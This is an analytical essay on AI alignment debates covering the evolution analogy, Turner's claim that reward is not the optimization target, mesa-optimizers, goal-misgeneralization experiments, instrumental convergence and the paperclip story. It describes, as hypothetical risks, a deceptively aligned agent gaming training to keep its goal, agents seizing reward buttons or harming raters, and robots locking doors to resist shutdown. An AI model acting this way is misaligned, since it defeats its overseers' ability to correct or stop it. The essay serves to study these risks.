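*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes a better objection, which is that evolution adjusts genomes, while gradient descent adjusts the network itself. A genome has to specify in advance a brain that will reliably want some abstract thing wherever it grows up, and that may be impossible for any genome of reasonable size. The AI equivalent would be to choose a network's architecture and training settings and hope that the right goal emerged, which nobody is trying to do. Evolution's failure at this harder task is therefore weak evidence about whether gradient descent will fail at its easier one.

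This seems right about current training, but it might not hold for every future system. Charlie Steiner suggested in *Natural selection vs gradient descent* that future systems might do much of their learning after gradient descent has produced them. Gradient descent would then be building a learner, as evolution did, and the analogy would fit better.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (January 2026) responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares use natural selection to argue that developers don't get what they train for. The essay proposes dog breeding as a better analogy because breeders, like AI developers, choose the environment and decide which behaviour to favour. Over thousands of years alongside people, dogs developed a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves,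 and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The essay grants that this might not be enough for a superintelligence, since superintelligent dogs might replace humans with owners who would play with them more.

The same essay connects the book's error with the one Turner described. It argues that faulting humans for not maximizing fitness in every possible environment is like faulting a language model for not maximizing reward in every possible environment. Training produces behaviour suited to the situations that came up in training. This is a fair complaint about using fitness as a standard of success. But dogs also confirm the basic premise of the analogy, since breeders selected them for pleasing people and got animals that want walks, food and company but have no desire to satisfy a breeder's criteria.

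The breeding analogy also overstates how much control developers have. According to the essay, developers have complete control over the reward function and can reward whatever they like. But they can reward only what they can detect, so a rater who cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one will reward both.

Perhaps the most interesting difference that both 2026 essays leave between evolution and AI training is that early humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so they could not have wanted it as such. A current language model can define it on request. *Selective breeding* takes this as grounds for hope, because a model that has the concept of human welfare could learn to be motivated by it. But as Turner conceded in 2025, the model also has the concept of reward, which makes reward-seeking easier to learn. The analogy therefore now gives weaker support to Turner's side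 of the dispute as well as to Yudkowsky's.

### How much of the analogy survives

In item 15 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also uses evolution to predict when alignment will fail. By his estimate, humans took up farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise. They departed from fitness only later, in a quick burst of technology that included contraception. He likewise expects AI systems to seem aligned until a rapid gain in ability breaks many safeguards at about the same time.

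Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, answered that the sudden growth in human capabilities had causes peculiar to evolution. In an ordinary animal species, each generation performs billions of steps of learning but passes on only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. A species that starts to keep what it learns can therefore improve very suddenly. AI training already keeps its progress, so it can't make a similar leap by starting to do so. Pope's argument weakens the forecast of a sudden break, but it doesn't affect the claim that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that pursues another.

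Sotala makes nearly the same distinction in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*. He accepts a weak form of the evolution argument, that an AI's behaviour might diverge by an unknown amount from what its trainers wanted once circumstances change, but rejects a strong form that treats human history as evidence of a sharp break. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* also accepts a weak form, that a selection process can produce something whose goal is not to meet the selection criterion.

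The essay mainly objects that people still reason from the analogy when they could look at trained systems. Similarly, nobody would estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine by starting from the number killed in a typical war. The essay allows that broad analogies may have been a reasonable part of a best guess in 2005, which matters for judging the early writers. A commenter replied that the underlying argument does not depend on evolution. Training a complicated system to a low loss doesn't reveal how the system achieves it, so the loss alone isn't enough to predict how the system will behave in new conditions. Evolution is one piece of evidence for this, and the maze agent that might seek either doors or red objects illustrates it just as well.

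### Two branches in "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky opens the part of *AGI Ruin* on alignment in the voice of a naive reader who thinks machine learning works like a genie. This reader believes that you state a wish as a "loss function", add computing power and get the wish. Items 16 to 21, which are part of Yudkowsky's answer, fit together as a single argument with two branches, though he doesn't present them as one.

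**If the agent's goal is reward**, it can get a high reward signal by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the people who generate that signal, as Yudkowsky points out in item 18. In item 19 he describes a powerful agent that kills everyone before they can react and then controls its reward button forever. In item 20 he adds that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so an agent that perfectly learned what they reward would also learn the errors.

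In item 16, Yudkowsky denies that training an agent hard on an exact loss function makes it keep pursuing that loss function in new environments. In item 17, he adds that nobody knows how to put a particular goal into a system or check that it is there. The agent's goal is then whatever training happened to produce, and it won't correct itself as the agent becomes more capable. As Yudkowsky explains in item 21, a false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training can correct, but a wrong goal that gets a perfect score in training produces no error to correct.

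On the first branch, the trash robot seizes and guards its button. On the second, it might want objects to fall into bins, and with enough power it would manufacture bins and things to drop into them. Accepting everything in Turner's essay would only move someone from the first branch to the second.

### Two ways of reading the list

Turner, by contrast, took items 18 and 19 as signs that Yudkowsky thinks of reward as the thing an agent maximizes, or ought to maximize. He also suspected that the joke about the genie was partly serious, and that Yudkowsky thought of a loss function as a kind of wish. As evidence, he quoted another remark by Yudkowsky that alignment would be easier if a loss function exactly captured what we wanted.

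Turner sees this as the same mistake as treating reward as a ranking of outcomes. He asked what it could mean for a loss function to be "aligned" with writing good novels. It might mean that a system can get a low loss only by writing a good novel. It might mean that, in some mathematical idealization, the loss is lowest for text we would rightly call a good novel. Or it might mean that training on this loss will produce a model that writes good novels when asked. These are different properties, and a developer mostly needs the last, which depends on the whole training process, not just the loss function.

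On the conditional reading, Yudkowsky describes what would happen *if* an agent pursued reward, without predicting that it will. Most of the wording supports this. In item 16, he flatly denies that training creates an agent that pursues the training target. In item 18, he describes a disaster that follows "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", which only makes sense if he doubts that it will. He begins the main claim of item 20 with "if", and in item 19 he mentions "whatever goal accidentally ends up being inner-optimized over". Even in the remark that Turner quoted, he goes on to say that alignment would still not be easy, because outer optimization doesn't create good inner alignment.

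A November 2021 exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky provides similar evidence. They discussed Shah's summary of an argument that Yudkowsky had made to Richard Ngo. In the summary, developers select for systems that do impressive things, and this eventually produces systems that plan effectively, but the selection "does not constrain the goals towards which those plans are aimed", and most such goals would give a system reasons to seek power. Reward is not part of the argument. Yudkowsky corrected several other sentences in the summary but not the one about selection and goals. He did object to the conclusion that catastrophe follows "unless we find a way to constrain the goals", saying that he would not divide up the problem that way.

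### "On-paper design properties"

One sentence in item 19 fits Turner's reading better. Yudkowsky writes that, to the extent that the current paradigm works at all, its "on-paper design properties" imply that it works only for aligning an AI to "known direct functions of sense data and reward functions". This claim could mean three things.

The sentence could be a prediction that trained networks will come to want reward or certain sense data, but he probably didn't mean that, because it would contradict item 16, only three items earlier. It could be an idealization based on the mathematics of ideal learning, in which the best possible policy does get the most reward. The words "on paper" suggest this reading. Or it could refer to what developers can write down. They can compute a loss from camera images or button presses, but not from whether people are really safe, because no program can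 measure that directly.

The last two are both true, and Yudkowsky probably had a mixture of them in mind. Neither shows that training is better at producing agents that care about reward than at producing agents that care about the world. A person watching through a camera can reward a robot for picking up trash, and the robot may come to care about trash. Yudkowsky allows for this, but calls it an accident. Turner replied that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably care about its reward or its camera images either. By the reasoning of item 16, it would also be an accident if an agent came to care about those.

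So Turner found a real flaw in item 19. Yudkowsky treats reward as the goal that current methods would produce if they worked, and goals about the world as lucky exceptions, but his own earlier item doesn't support that asymmetry. The flaw doesn't show that he misunderstood the distinction, which he states clearly and uses elsewhere in the list. Correcting it wouldn't make the list more hopeful either, because the corrected claim would be that nobody knows how to aim an AI at any chosen goal, including reward, and item 17 already comes close to this.

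They still disagree about what developers should work on. Turner thinks that looking for a reward function that is safe to maximize is a distraction, since a well-trained agent won't maximize it. Yudkowsky's point about human raters holds even if Turner is right about this. Suppose a rater judges the trash robot by how clean the floor looks, and the robot pushes trash under a rug. The reward makes the robot more likely to do this again, whether it cares about reward, clean-looking floors or nothing at all. An inaccurate reward therefore does damage through the updates it causes, even if no agent pursues it.

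### What each branch still has to prove

Every possible goal is either reward or something else, so the two branches cover all the cases. This makes the argument look stronger than it is, because the second branch also includes systems with no stable goal and systems whose goals are roughly what their developers wanted. Let p be the probability that a powerful trained agent pursues reward, a the probability of disaster if it does, and b the probability of disaster if it doesn't. The overall probability of disaster is then

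p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. The overall probability is then 0.84 if p is 0.9 and 0.36 if p is 0.1, so it matters a great deal whether Turner is right about reward. If a and b are both 0.9, the overall probability is 0.9 whatever p is. Yudkowsky's position is close to the second case, which explains why he could treat the question of reward so casually and why his argument mainly has to show that b is high.

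The first branch requires showing that training will produce an agent that pursues reward, which item 16 gives reasons to doubt. The agent must also understand that it could control the reward signal, and care about reward over a long enough period for permanent control to be worth the risk. An agent that wanted only a high score on its current task might cheat and then stop.

The second branch needs a reason to think that a goal nobody chose will be dangerous. Human evolution shows that the resulting goal can differ from the training target, but not how much it will differ in another process. Yudkowsky's reason, in items 21 and 22, is that general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which training can find and which then works almost everywhere, whereas good goals have no such core. He concludes that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will.

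Turner disputed that conclusion with an example about bananas. Suppose developers want a future full of bananas, but their AI cares about fruit of all kinds and only pretends to care about bananas. Once powerful, it will fill the world with assorted fruit. Turner argued that this AI had the wrong goal all along, so its behavior doesn't show alignment failing to carry over. If the AI instead came to care about bananas early in training, it would have the reason Omohundro described for protecting that goal, and would try to steer its later training to preserve it. Turner called this argument reasonably strong but not airtight. It depends on the developers instilling the right goal early. Until they can look inside the system, they can't tell whether it wants bananas or is pretending to, because it would behave the same way in either case.

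## Learned optimizers with goals of their own, and who drew the distinction first

The AI that only pretends to care about bananas has a different goal from the one its developers are training it for. The standard vocabulary for this situation comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the report that Mikulik co-wrote. Three years later, Hubinger and van Merwijk told Turner that the report already contained the point of his essay. Turner answered that they were describing only half of his point. All three accepted that a trained agent's goal may differ from reward, but Turner also held that reward doesn't specify a goal at all.

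### Two optimizers and two objectives

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches for weights that score well in training, but image classifiers generally don't, because they sort pictures without searching. A network might do better at a hard task if it learned to plan, however, and gradient descent would then have produced a second optimizer.

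The learning algorithm is the base optimizer, and its base objective is the criterion it uses to choose between networks. In reinforcement learning this is usually the expected return. The network that has learned to plan is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta"), and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between actions. Programmers write the base objective or train a model to supply it, but nobody writes the mesa-objective, which is one that happened to produce good scores.

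Hubinger and colleagues summarize the relationship in two lines, on the assumption that the network plans perfectly for its own objective:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ]

π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights and π for a policy. In the lower line, the network adopts the policy that scores best on its own objective, the mesa-objective. In the upper line, training searches for the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects the upper line only through the policy it leads to, so training never compares the two objectives directly, and a network with the wrong goal can still get a perfect score if it behaves correctly.

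### An agent that collects keys

Matthew Barnett, who wrote several posts on the subject in 2019 and 2020, proposed a simple environment to show this. An agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up a key by walking onto it. If it walks onto a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent gets a reward of 1.

Suppose every training maze has 2 keys and 10 chests. An agent that wants to open chests picks up both keys and opens two chests, for a return of 2. An agent that wants keys also picks up both, and it will almost certainly walk into chests while crossing such a crowded maze. It therefore gets a return of 2 as well, so training does not select for one agent over the other.

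The two agents behave differently in a maze with 10 keys and 2 chests, with enough time to reach six objects. The chest-seeker takes two keys, opens both chests and again earns 2. The key-seeker goes efficiently from key to key, collects six and may earn nothing. It still navigates well, but its goal was always to collect keys. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent like this pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it. A robustly aligned agent's objective would still agree in new situations.

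A third agent might want reward itself. It would behave like the chest-seeker in both mazes, so telling them apart would require another test, such as adding a lever that increases the reward by 100 without opening anything. Of the three agents, only the reward-seeker would pull it.

It is not obvious which agent would then be robustly aligned under the framework. It is the chest-seeker if the base objective is the number of chests opened, but the agent that pulls the lever if the base objective is whatever number the reward program outputs. In their maze example, Hubinger and colleagues write the base objective as "1 if reached a door, 0 otherwise", which favours counting the chest-seeker as aligned. But they also use "base objective" for expected return, so a reader could conclude that a perfectly aligned agent would be a reward maximizer.

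### Why the match may hold only in training

Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways in which a wrong goal can produce good behaviour for a time. Three of them use a cleaning robot:

| Type | What the robot wants | Why it cleans in training | What it may do later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect alignment | To sweep dusty floors | Sweeping makes floors clean | Scatters the dust and sweeps it up again |
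| Instrumental alignment | Dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest place to find dust | Vacuums the soil out of a potted plant |
| Suboptimality alignment | Less stuff in existence | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | Stops cleaning once it learns the truth |

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes approximate alignment, in which the network's objective differs slightly from the base objective because the network can't represent it exactly. The key-seeker is a case of side-effect alignment. None of the robots in the table wants reward.

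They also give reasons to expect goals like these. One is that training data often fits more than one goal. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, that nothing else turns it on, and that reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants lamplight will press equally often. The delay in the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but a process that scores only what the agents do can't use that information to choose between them.

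A learned optimizer may also have a different goal because pursuing the base objective directly can take too much calculation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can protect its toes without working that out. This argument is weaker for reward in current language models, because they have already read about reward.

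Hubinger and colleagues also consider how gradient descent builds a network. It adjusts each weight to improve the score given the rest of the network at that point, so a component that helps only in combination with others tends to develop after them. The key-seeker needs to model how its moves lead to keys, while an agent pursuing the base objective would also need to model how keys lead to opened chests. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a system to become good at pursuing proxies first and possibly better aligned later. The argument is informal, as they acknowledge, but it concerns how updates change a network and not just which finished network would score best.

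### What people had said before 2019

Hubinger and colleagues submitted their paper on 5 June 2019, and Hubinger later said they had started writing it about a year earlier. They wanted to replace the term "optimization daemon", which they thought was misleading because it came from discussions of human evolution and made the learned system sound like a person.

The Arbital article *Optimization daemons*, probably from 2016, contains part of the idea. It explains that a selection process may create an optimizer whose goal merely correlated with what the process selected for. Its classic example is the human brain, which natural selection produced. It also describes a hypothetical advanced AI that heavily optimizes one of its internal systems until such an optimizer, or daemon, emerges and takes over the AI. The daemon's goal is to maximize something that used to correlate with the amount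 of available memory. The article does not discuss reward.

Wei Dai's mailing-list message of December 2003 is further from the later idea of learned optimizers with their own goals than its reputation suggests. *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment* reproduces it in full. Dai asked why people are no longer "faithful servants" of their genes. He answered that genes relied on built-in desires, which birth control bypasses, and on beliefs, such as belief in a God who wants people to have children. He feared that a superintelligence would just as easily bypass any desires its makers built in, and would find their justifications for being friendly to humans silly. He was warning that a mind may escape the purposes of whatever made it, but he said little about what goal a training process would give the mind to begin with.

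Turner recalled only one earlier statement about how reward shapes an agent's computations, a comment by Dai "from a few years back". He can't have meant the 2003 message, which is far too old and doesn't discuss how learning changes a network.

The clearest precursor is a section of K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in January 2019. Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, titled the section "Reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents". He rejected two ideas that he found in some discussions of AI safety: that reinforcement learning systems are agents that seek reward, and that reward is analogous to a utility function.

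Drexler argued from how reinforcement learning was used in practice that rewards guide training and "are not sources of value for agents". DeepMind had trained agents to play several Atari games whose scores were on different scales. If reward measured how much an outcome was worth, researchers could have rescaled the scores and added them up. This didn't work, and they had to keep adjusting the rewards so that each game provided a useful learning signal at each stage of training. Many training setups also pool the experience of agents running in parallel, so an individual agent doesn't learn only from "its own" rewards. And training doesn't always produce an agent, since researchers have used reinforcement learning to design the layout of other networks.

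That covers both of Turner's main claims, three and a half years before his essay. When a commenter quoted the section to him, Turner wrote that he should probably read the report, since it had made these points well before he did. Drexler's observation also supports Turner on the history, because Drexler had noticed the same confusion in 2019 and had no stake in the later argument. But Drexler doesn't explain how a particular reward changes a particular network. He also didn't think his point made reinforcement learning safe. He imagined that a system with internet access and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts might crash a power grid to profit from a falling share price.

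### Statements from late 2019 and 2020

Mikulik's *Utility ≠ Reward* followed the joint paper later in 2019. It mostly explains that paper, but near the end it adds a new suggestion. The joint paper had divided the problem into outer and inner alignment, and Mikulik pointed out that developers might not have to solve the two separately. They could try to design training to produce a good learned goal, even if the base objective did not match that goal. He was drawn to this approach, which would treat everything except the learned goal as "merely levers". This is very close to Turner's view that engineers should choose rewards based on how the rewards change a network.

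In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (Barnett, 2019), Barnett argued that the 2019 definitions assumed too much. He considered a small network that learns to walk to the nearest key by following a wall until it sees one. Because the network doesn't search through plans, it isn't a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it fails in the new maze in exactly the way that worried them. Humans, who were supposed to be the prime example, don't clearly meet the definition either, since most of what they do is habit.

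One of the paper's co-authors replied that he was happy to give up the claim that trained agents are optimizers. For him the main claim was that "their intrinsic goals are distinct from the reward", however one describes those goals. Another participant worried that most readers of the paper came away fearing only a network whose search, world model and utility function are all explicit.

Another commenter compared three prisoners. Alice plans her escape every waking moment, Carol never plans one, and Bob lives like Carol except that each day he spends half an hour watching the guards and half an hour thinking hard about how to get out. Bob is psychologically similar to Carol, but a prison should guard against him almost as carefully as against Alice. A trained system could likewise act mostly from habit and still be dangerous because of the little planning it does.

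Barnett followed this in January 2020 with *malign generalization without internal search*, in which an agent switches between heuristics depending on its situation. For example, a simulated spacecraft that has only landed on red pads may fire its thrusters according to where the red ground is. A commenter suggested ants as a borderline case. A colony finds food through simple rules that each ant follows, and the same rules occasionally send a column of ants round in a "death spiral".

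Barnett later cited his posts as evidence that people had made both of Turner's points by 2019. The posts show that he didn't expect a network to pursue reward just because it was trained with reward, but not that he thought reward expresses no goal. In the January post he still wrote of "the objective function we used during training". He also remembered that many people had disagreed with him at the time, usually by insisting that humans really are roughly optimizers. They were disagreeing about whether trained systems optimize anything, so this isn't evidence that they expected those systems to optimize reward.

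Ngo came closer to Turner's second point in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020). He called the objective function developers' most powerful tool, not because it defines what an agent wants, but because "samples drawn from it shape that agent's motivations and cognition". He concluded that people should worry less about what would score highest on an objective function in theory, since an agent never encounters those extremes in training. Turner agreed with the passage when Ngo quoted it to him, but thought it too mild to correct the mistakes he saw.

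### The experiments of 2021 and 2022

In 2021 Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and others produced the predicted failures in real systems. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent earns reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. They also built Barnett's maze, which had twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

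They repeated the CoinRun training with the coin in a random position in some of the levels. Randomizing the position in only 2 percent of levels made the agent much better at going to the coin in the test. The reward was always for reaching the coin, but agents behaved as if they had different goals, depending on which situations they had met in training.

Shah and his colleagues at DeepMind published further examples in October 2022, from the project they had begun the year before. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and kept losing reward, even though it could observe its reward. Of all these experiments, this one counts most directly against the idea that training on reward produces a reward maximizer,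 because an agent that wanted reward and understood what it observed would have stopped following. However, the agent may never have learned to use its observations of reward, since following its partner had always worked.

Another of their examples involved no reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. When given an expression with no unknowns, it still asked needless questions, such as "What's 6?" A model can evidently learn a different task from the intended one without any reward.

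These experiments all test behaviour, so they show that agents competently pursued the wrong thing. They don't show whether the CoinRun agent was searching for a way to the end of the level or had just acquired a habit of running right, so they don't settle Barnett's argument with Hubinger and colleagues. They also show that several research teams understood the distinction between reward and learned goal clearly enough to design experiments around it, and that at least one had done so well before Turner's essay.

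### What Hubinger and van Merwijk claimed

In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, van Merwijk asked Turner what the essay's basic point added to the 2019 paper. Hubinger wrote that the paper was extremely explicit that nobody knows how to get an agent that actually optimizes for a specified reward function. Turner said this wasn't the main point he had in mind. A footnote in his essay already credited Mikulik with observing that an agent need not optimize for the reward that trained it. Turner, who had only skimmed the paper for this discussion, complained that it constantly refers to the reward function as an objective and that most of its arguments concern what training selects for. He wanted to know who else was asking which computations inside a network an update strengthens.

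Van Merwijk tried to isolate the disagreement with two sentences. In both, reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations that the model already performs, and it does not encode the model's goal. The sentences differ on whether the reward function is an objective function. He asked whether they also differ about anything that happens in the network. Turner said that calling reward an objective fails to communicate the mechanism and compared it to calling a blue cake red. Van Merwijk thought this made the disagreement a question of terminology.

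He also argued that nobody who had missed Turner's point could make sense of the paper's account of deceptive alignment, in which a system with a different goal behaves well so that training won't change that goal. The paper's example supports him. An agent starts in one corner of a three-by-three grid. Training scores it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It will make five runs, and training can change it only after the first and second.

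- If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B once in total.
- If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves it alone, and it reaches B on the other three.

The agent therefore goes to A twice. It doesn't want the reward it gets there, and it considers reward only because reward would change it. People who thought trained agents want reward by definition could not have come up with this example.

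But the same example also supports Turner's complaint. Hubinger and colleagues stipulate that after one wrong move, training replaces the agent's objective with the base objective. A real update would instead make going to B less likely, and it might leave the agent wanting A, wanting to avoid B, or wanting whatever else fits the runs so far. The stipulation keeps a toy example simple, but it treats the base objective as a goal that training would install if the agent didn't prevent it, which is the habit of thought Turner was objecting to. Turner complained only that most of the paper's arguments don't reason about mechanisms, and some do, such as the one about the order in which a network's components develop.

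Hubinger defended the word "objective" by saying that people often do write reward functions as objectives, and that someone who had AIXI could use it to build a reward maximizer directly. Turner replied that AIXI and other hand-built planners were the known exceptions, and that nobody would reach general AI that way. He eventually accepted that van Merwijk and his co-authors had "good implicit models" of how reward shapes a network, but said he would not have written the paper as they had. Van Merwijk answered that they had understood it explicitly. By later praising Mikulik's essay, Turner conceded much of the historical point, since Mikulik was one of those co-authors and was explaining the same work.

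### Whether denying that reward is an objective predicts anything

Suppose engineers train two trash robots with the same reward program, which gives a reward of 1 for each piece of trash binned and 10 for each press of a button. They lock the button in a cupboard while training one robot and leave it within reach while training the other. If the program is a ranking of outcomes, pressing the button ranks highest for both robots. If it is a source of updates, the robots were trained differently, because only the one that could reach the button could have been updated for pressing it. On this second view, we would expect that robot to be much more likely to press the button later.

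This is a real prediction, and it doesn't follow from the statement that learned goals may differ from reward. But van Merwijk made the same prediction while still calling reward an objective. He told Turner that he had been correcting people for some time, because one shouldn't generally expect wireheading unless the option is present in the training environment. The prediction follows from how updates work, which both men accepted, and denying that reward is an objective adds nothing to it. The CoinRun result is similar, since anyone can see why moving a few coins would help by asking which situations the agent met in training, whatever they call the reward.

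The wording could still affect what researchers try to do. The trainer in Turner's dog example would fail a strict test of outer alignment, because lifted paws aren't what the trainer wants. A dog that valued lifted paws for their own sake would pass the test of inner alignment. Yet rewarding lifted paws is a sensible way to teach a dog to stand. Researchers who think of reward as an objective may spend years looking for a reward that would be safe to maximize. Turner thought this had happened, and advised researchers to work on what goes on inside the agent instead. Mikulik had suggested much the same in 2019, more tentatively.

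Ngo accepted that good thinking inside the agent is the only thing that matters in the end, but considered this misleading as practical advice. Developers have few ways of influencing how an agent thinks, and he thought gradually improving the reward function was a very good one. Turner replied that he had relatively little idea how to improve a reward function for this purpose, because he didn't know which rewards produce which kinds of thinking. Ngo's position seems stronger, at least until somebody works that out. A developer who rejects the search for a safe objective must still choose some reward, and Turner's claim gives little guidance about which one.

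## Risk arguments that do not need a reward maximizer

The importance of the dispute over reward depends partly on how many of the classical risk arguments include the premise that the trained agent pursues reward. To check an argument, one can write out its premises, delete that one, and see whether the conclusion still follows. The deletion leaves open what the agent pursues, or whether it pursues anything. One branch of Yudkowsky's argument in *AGI Ruin* passes this test easily, because he already assumes there that the agent wants something other than reward. An argument that passes may still be unsound, since any of its remaining premises could be false.

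### Three robots and an off switch

Suppose a person is about to switch off an office trash robot for good. The robot could prevent this by locking a door, but it would lose a few minutes of work. Whether it locks the door depends on what kind of robot it is.

Suppose a robot wants trash in bins, and a person is coming to switch it off. The robot expects to bin 50 pieces a day for another 100 days if it stays on, so it locks the door because 5,000 binned pieces are better than none. It doesn't value survival for its own sake. If the person were replacing it with a newer robot that would bin 60 pieces a day over the same 100 days, switching it off would lead to 6,000 binned pieces, so it would leave the door open.

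Another robot wants reward and gets 1 unit of it for each piece. It too compares 5,000 with nothing and locks the door. A better replacement would not change its decision, because the replacement would get the reward instead. Its decision depends more on how far ahead it looks. If it cares only about reward before the end of the day, it has no reason to prevent a shutdown planned for tomorrow.

The last robot follows habits and has no overall goal. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, describes such a system, made of a huge number of rules like "if body is in hallway, move North". She expects that it could reliably tidy a house. Without a rule about off switches, the robot keeps picking up trash until it loses power. But it could still learn to avoid being switched off. If people sometimes switched it off during training, runs in which it happened to move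 out of reach would have lasted longer and earned more reward, so the updates would have strengthened that movement. The robot would then dodge a hand reaching for the switch, but it could not work out that locking the door would have the same effect.

The robot that wants trash binned and the robot that wants reward both lock the door to avoid being shut down, because each has a goal that extends past the shutdown and can plan to achieve it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the robot wanting reward.

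### Survival and resources

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources, survival and unchanged goals. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) expressed it as a series of conditionals about chess. If an agent's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once someone turns it off, then it should try to stay on. Similar conditionals cover getting resources, resisting changes to the goal, making copies of itself and improving its algorithms, and none of them mentions reward. Omohundro applied the same logic to committees, companies and insect hives, and allowed exceptions for odd goals such as turning oneself off.

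*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues more cautiously that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Its argument for self-preservation concerns agents whose final goals extend some way into the future. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could use more and more resources to check the count, though only if checking had no relevant downside and no other action served its goal better. Bostrom also notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks efficient technology or faces rivals of similar power.

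Both versions pass the test, and both depend on the agent having a goal about the future and reliably acting on it. Omohundro gave an argument for expecting this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his 2008 talk. He said self-improvement will push powerful systems towards the same design, whether engineers use neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its energy, and other agents can exploit it. A system that examines its own code would look for every such weakness. After removing them, it would behave like a rational economic agent with a utility function.

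Bostrom doubts that the pressure is so general. An agent that never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs, and it saves effort by leaving them alone. Grace adds that attempts to repair inconsistent preferences can fail. In her example, an agent prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it ranks oranges sometimes above pears and sometimes below them, so it decides to value the two equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, but now values bananas and pears equally. Grace suspects that most repairs would do better, but says she doesn't know.

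### Which goals an intelligent machine could have

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom states it, is that an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent could use that skill to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate digits of pi. The thesis is a warning against assuming that a very intelligent machine will be wise or kind. It makes no claim about how an agent gets its goal, so it has no premise about reward.

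The orthogonality thesis supports very little by itself. Bostrom says in a footnote that it concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice. Taylor finds the words "in principle" ambiguous, because an agent might exist for every combination of intelligence and goal even if some combinations are much more natural and likely than others. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the claim that engineers could design an AI for any goal from the claim that one AI could switch between arbitrary goals as it runs. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* accepts that facts alone don't dictate a final goal, but finds this a weak argument about how an AI would pursue one.

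The conclusion that AI is dangerous requires the further assumption that a powerful AI will actually have a goal that is bad for people, keep that goal, and put it above everything else. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a philosophical commentary on the book, identifies this assumption. When Bostrom answers critics of orthogonality, he appeals to the possibility of final goals that are "dynamically stable and overwhelming". An AI could plausibly have such goals, but whether training tends to produce them is an empirical question that the orthogonality thesis doesn't address.

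### Two versions of the paperclip story

The paperclip maximizer is a story that combines orthogonality and instrumental convergence. An AI whose only goal is to have more paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including people. According to *Paperclip Maximizer*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky later said he had intended a story in which people gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. Many readers have instead taken it as a story about an AI that someone told to make paperclips.

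Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story assumes that training misses its target and leaves the AI with a stable, unlimited goal, which need not be to maximize reward. The popular version assumes that the AI acquires the goal people gave it, which is reasonable if programmers write the goal into a planner. But if they train a policy by rewarding it for each paperclip, the story has to assume that the policy will want whatever its reward measures, which is close to assuming that it will maximize reward. The policy might equally come to want bent wire or a busy factory, or have no particular goal.

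Yudkowsky's later explanation is weak evidence of what he originally meant, but his essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) offers some support for it. In the essay, "a universe tiled with paperclips" is what remains when human values no longer guide the future, and nobody asks for paperclips.

### A missing value and a missing nose

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human values reliably and in detail. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feeling of having made a discovery but doesn't care whether it has discovered anything. That mind resembles a wireheader, but Yudkowsky includes it to show what can go wrong when one value is missing,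 not to predict that training on reward will produce it.

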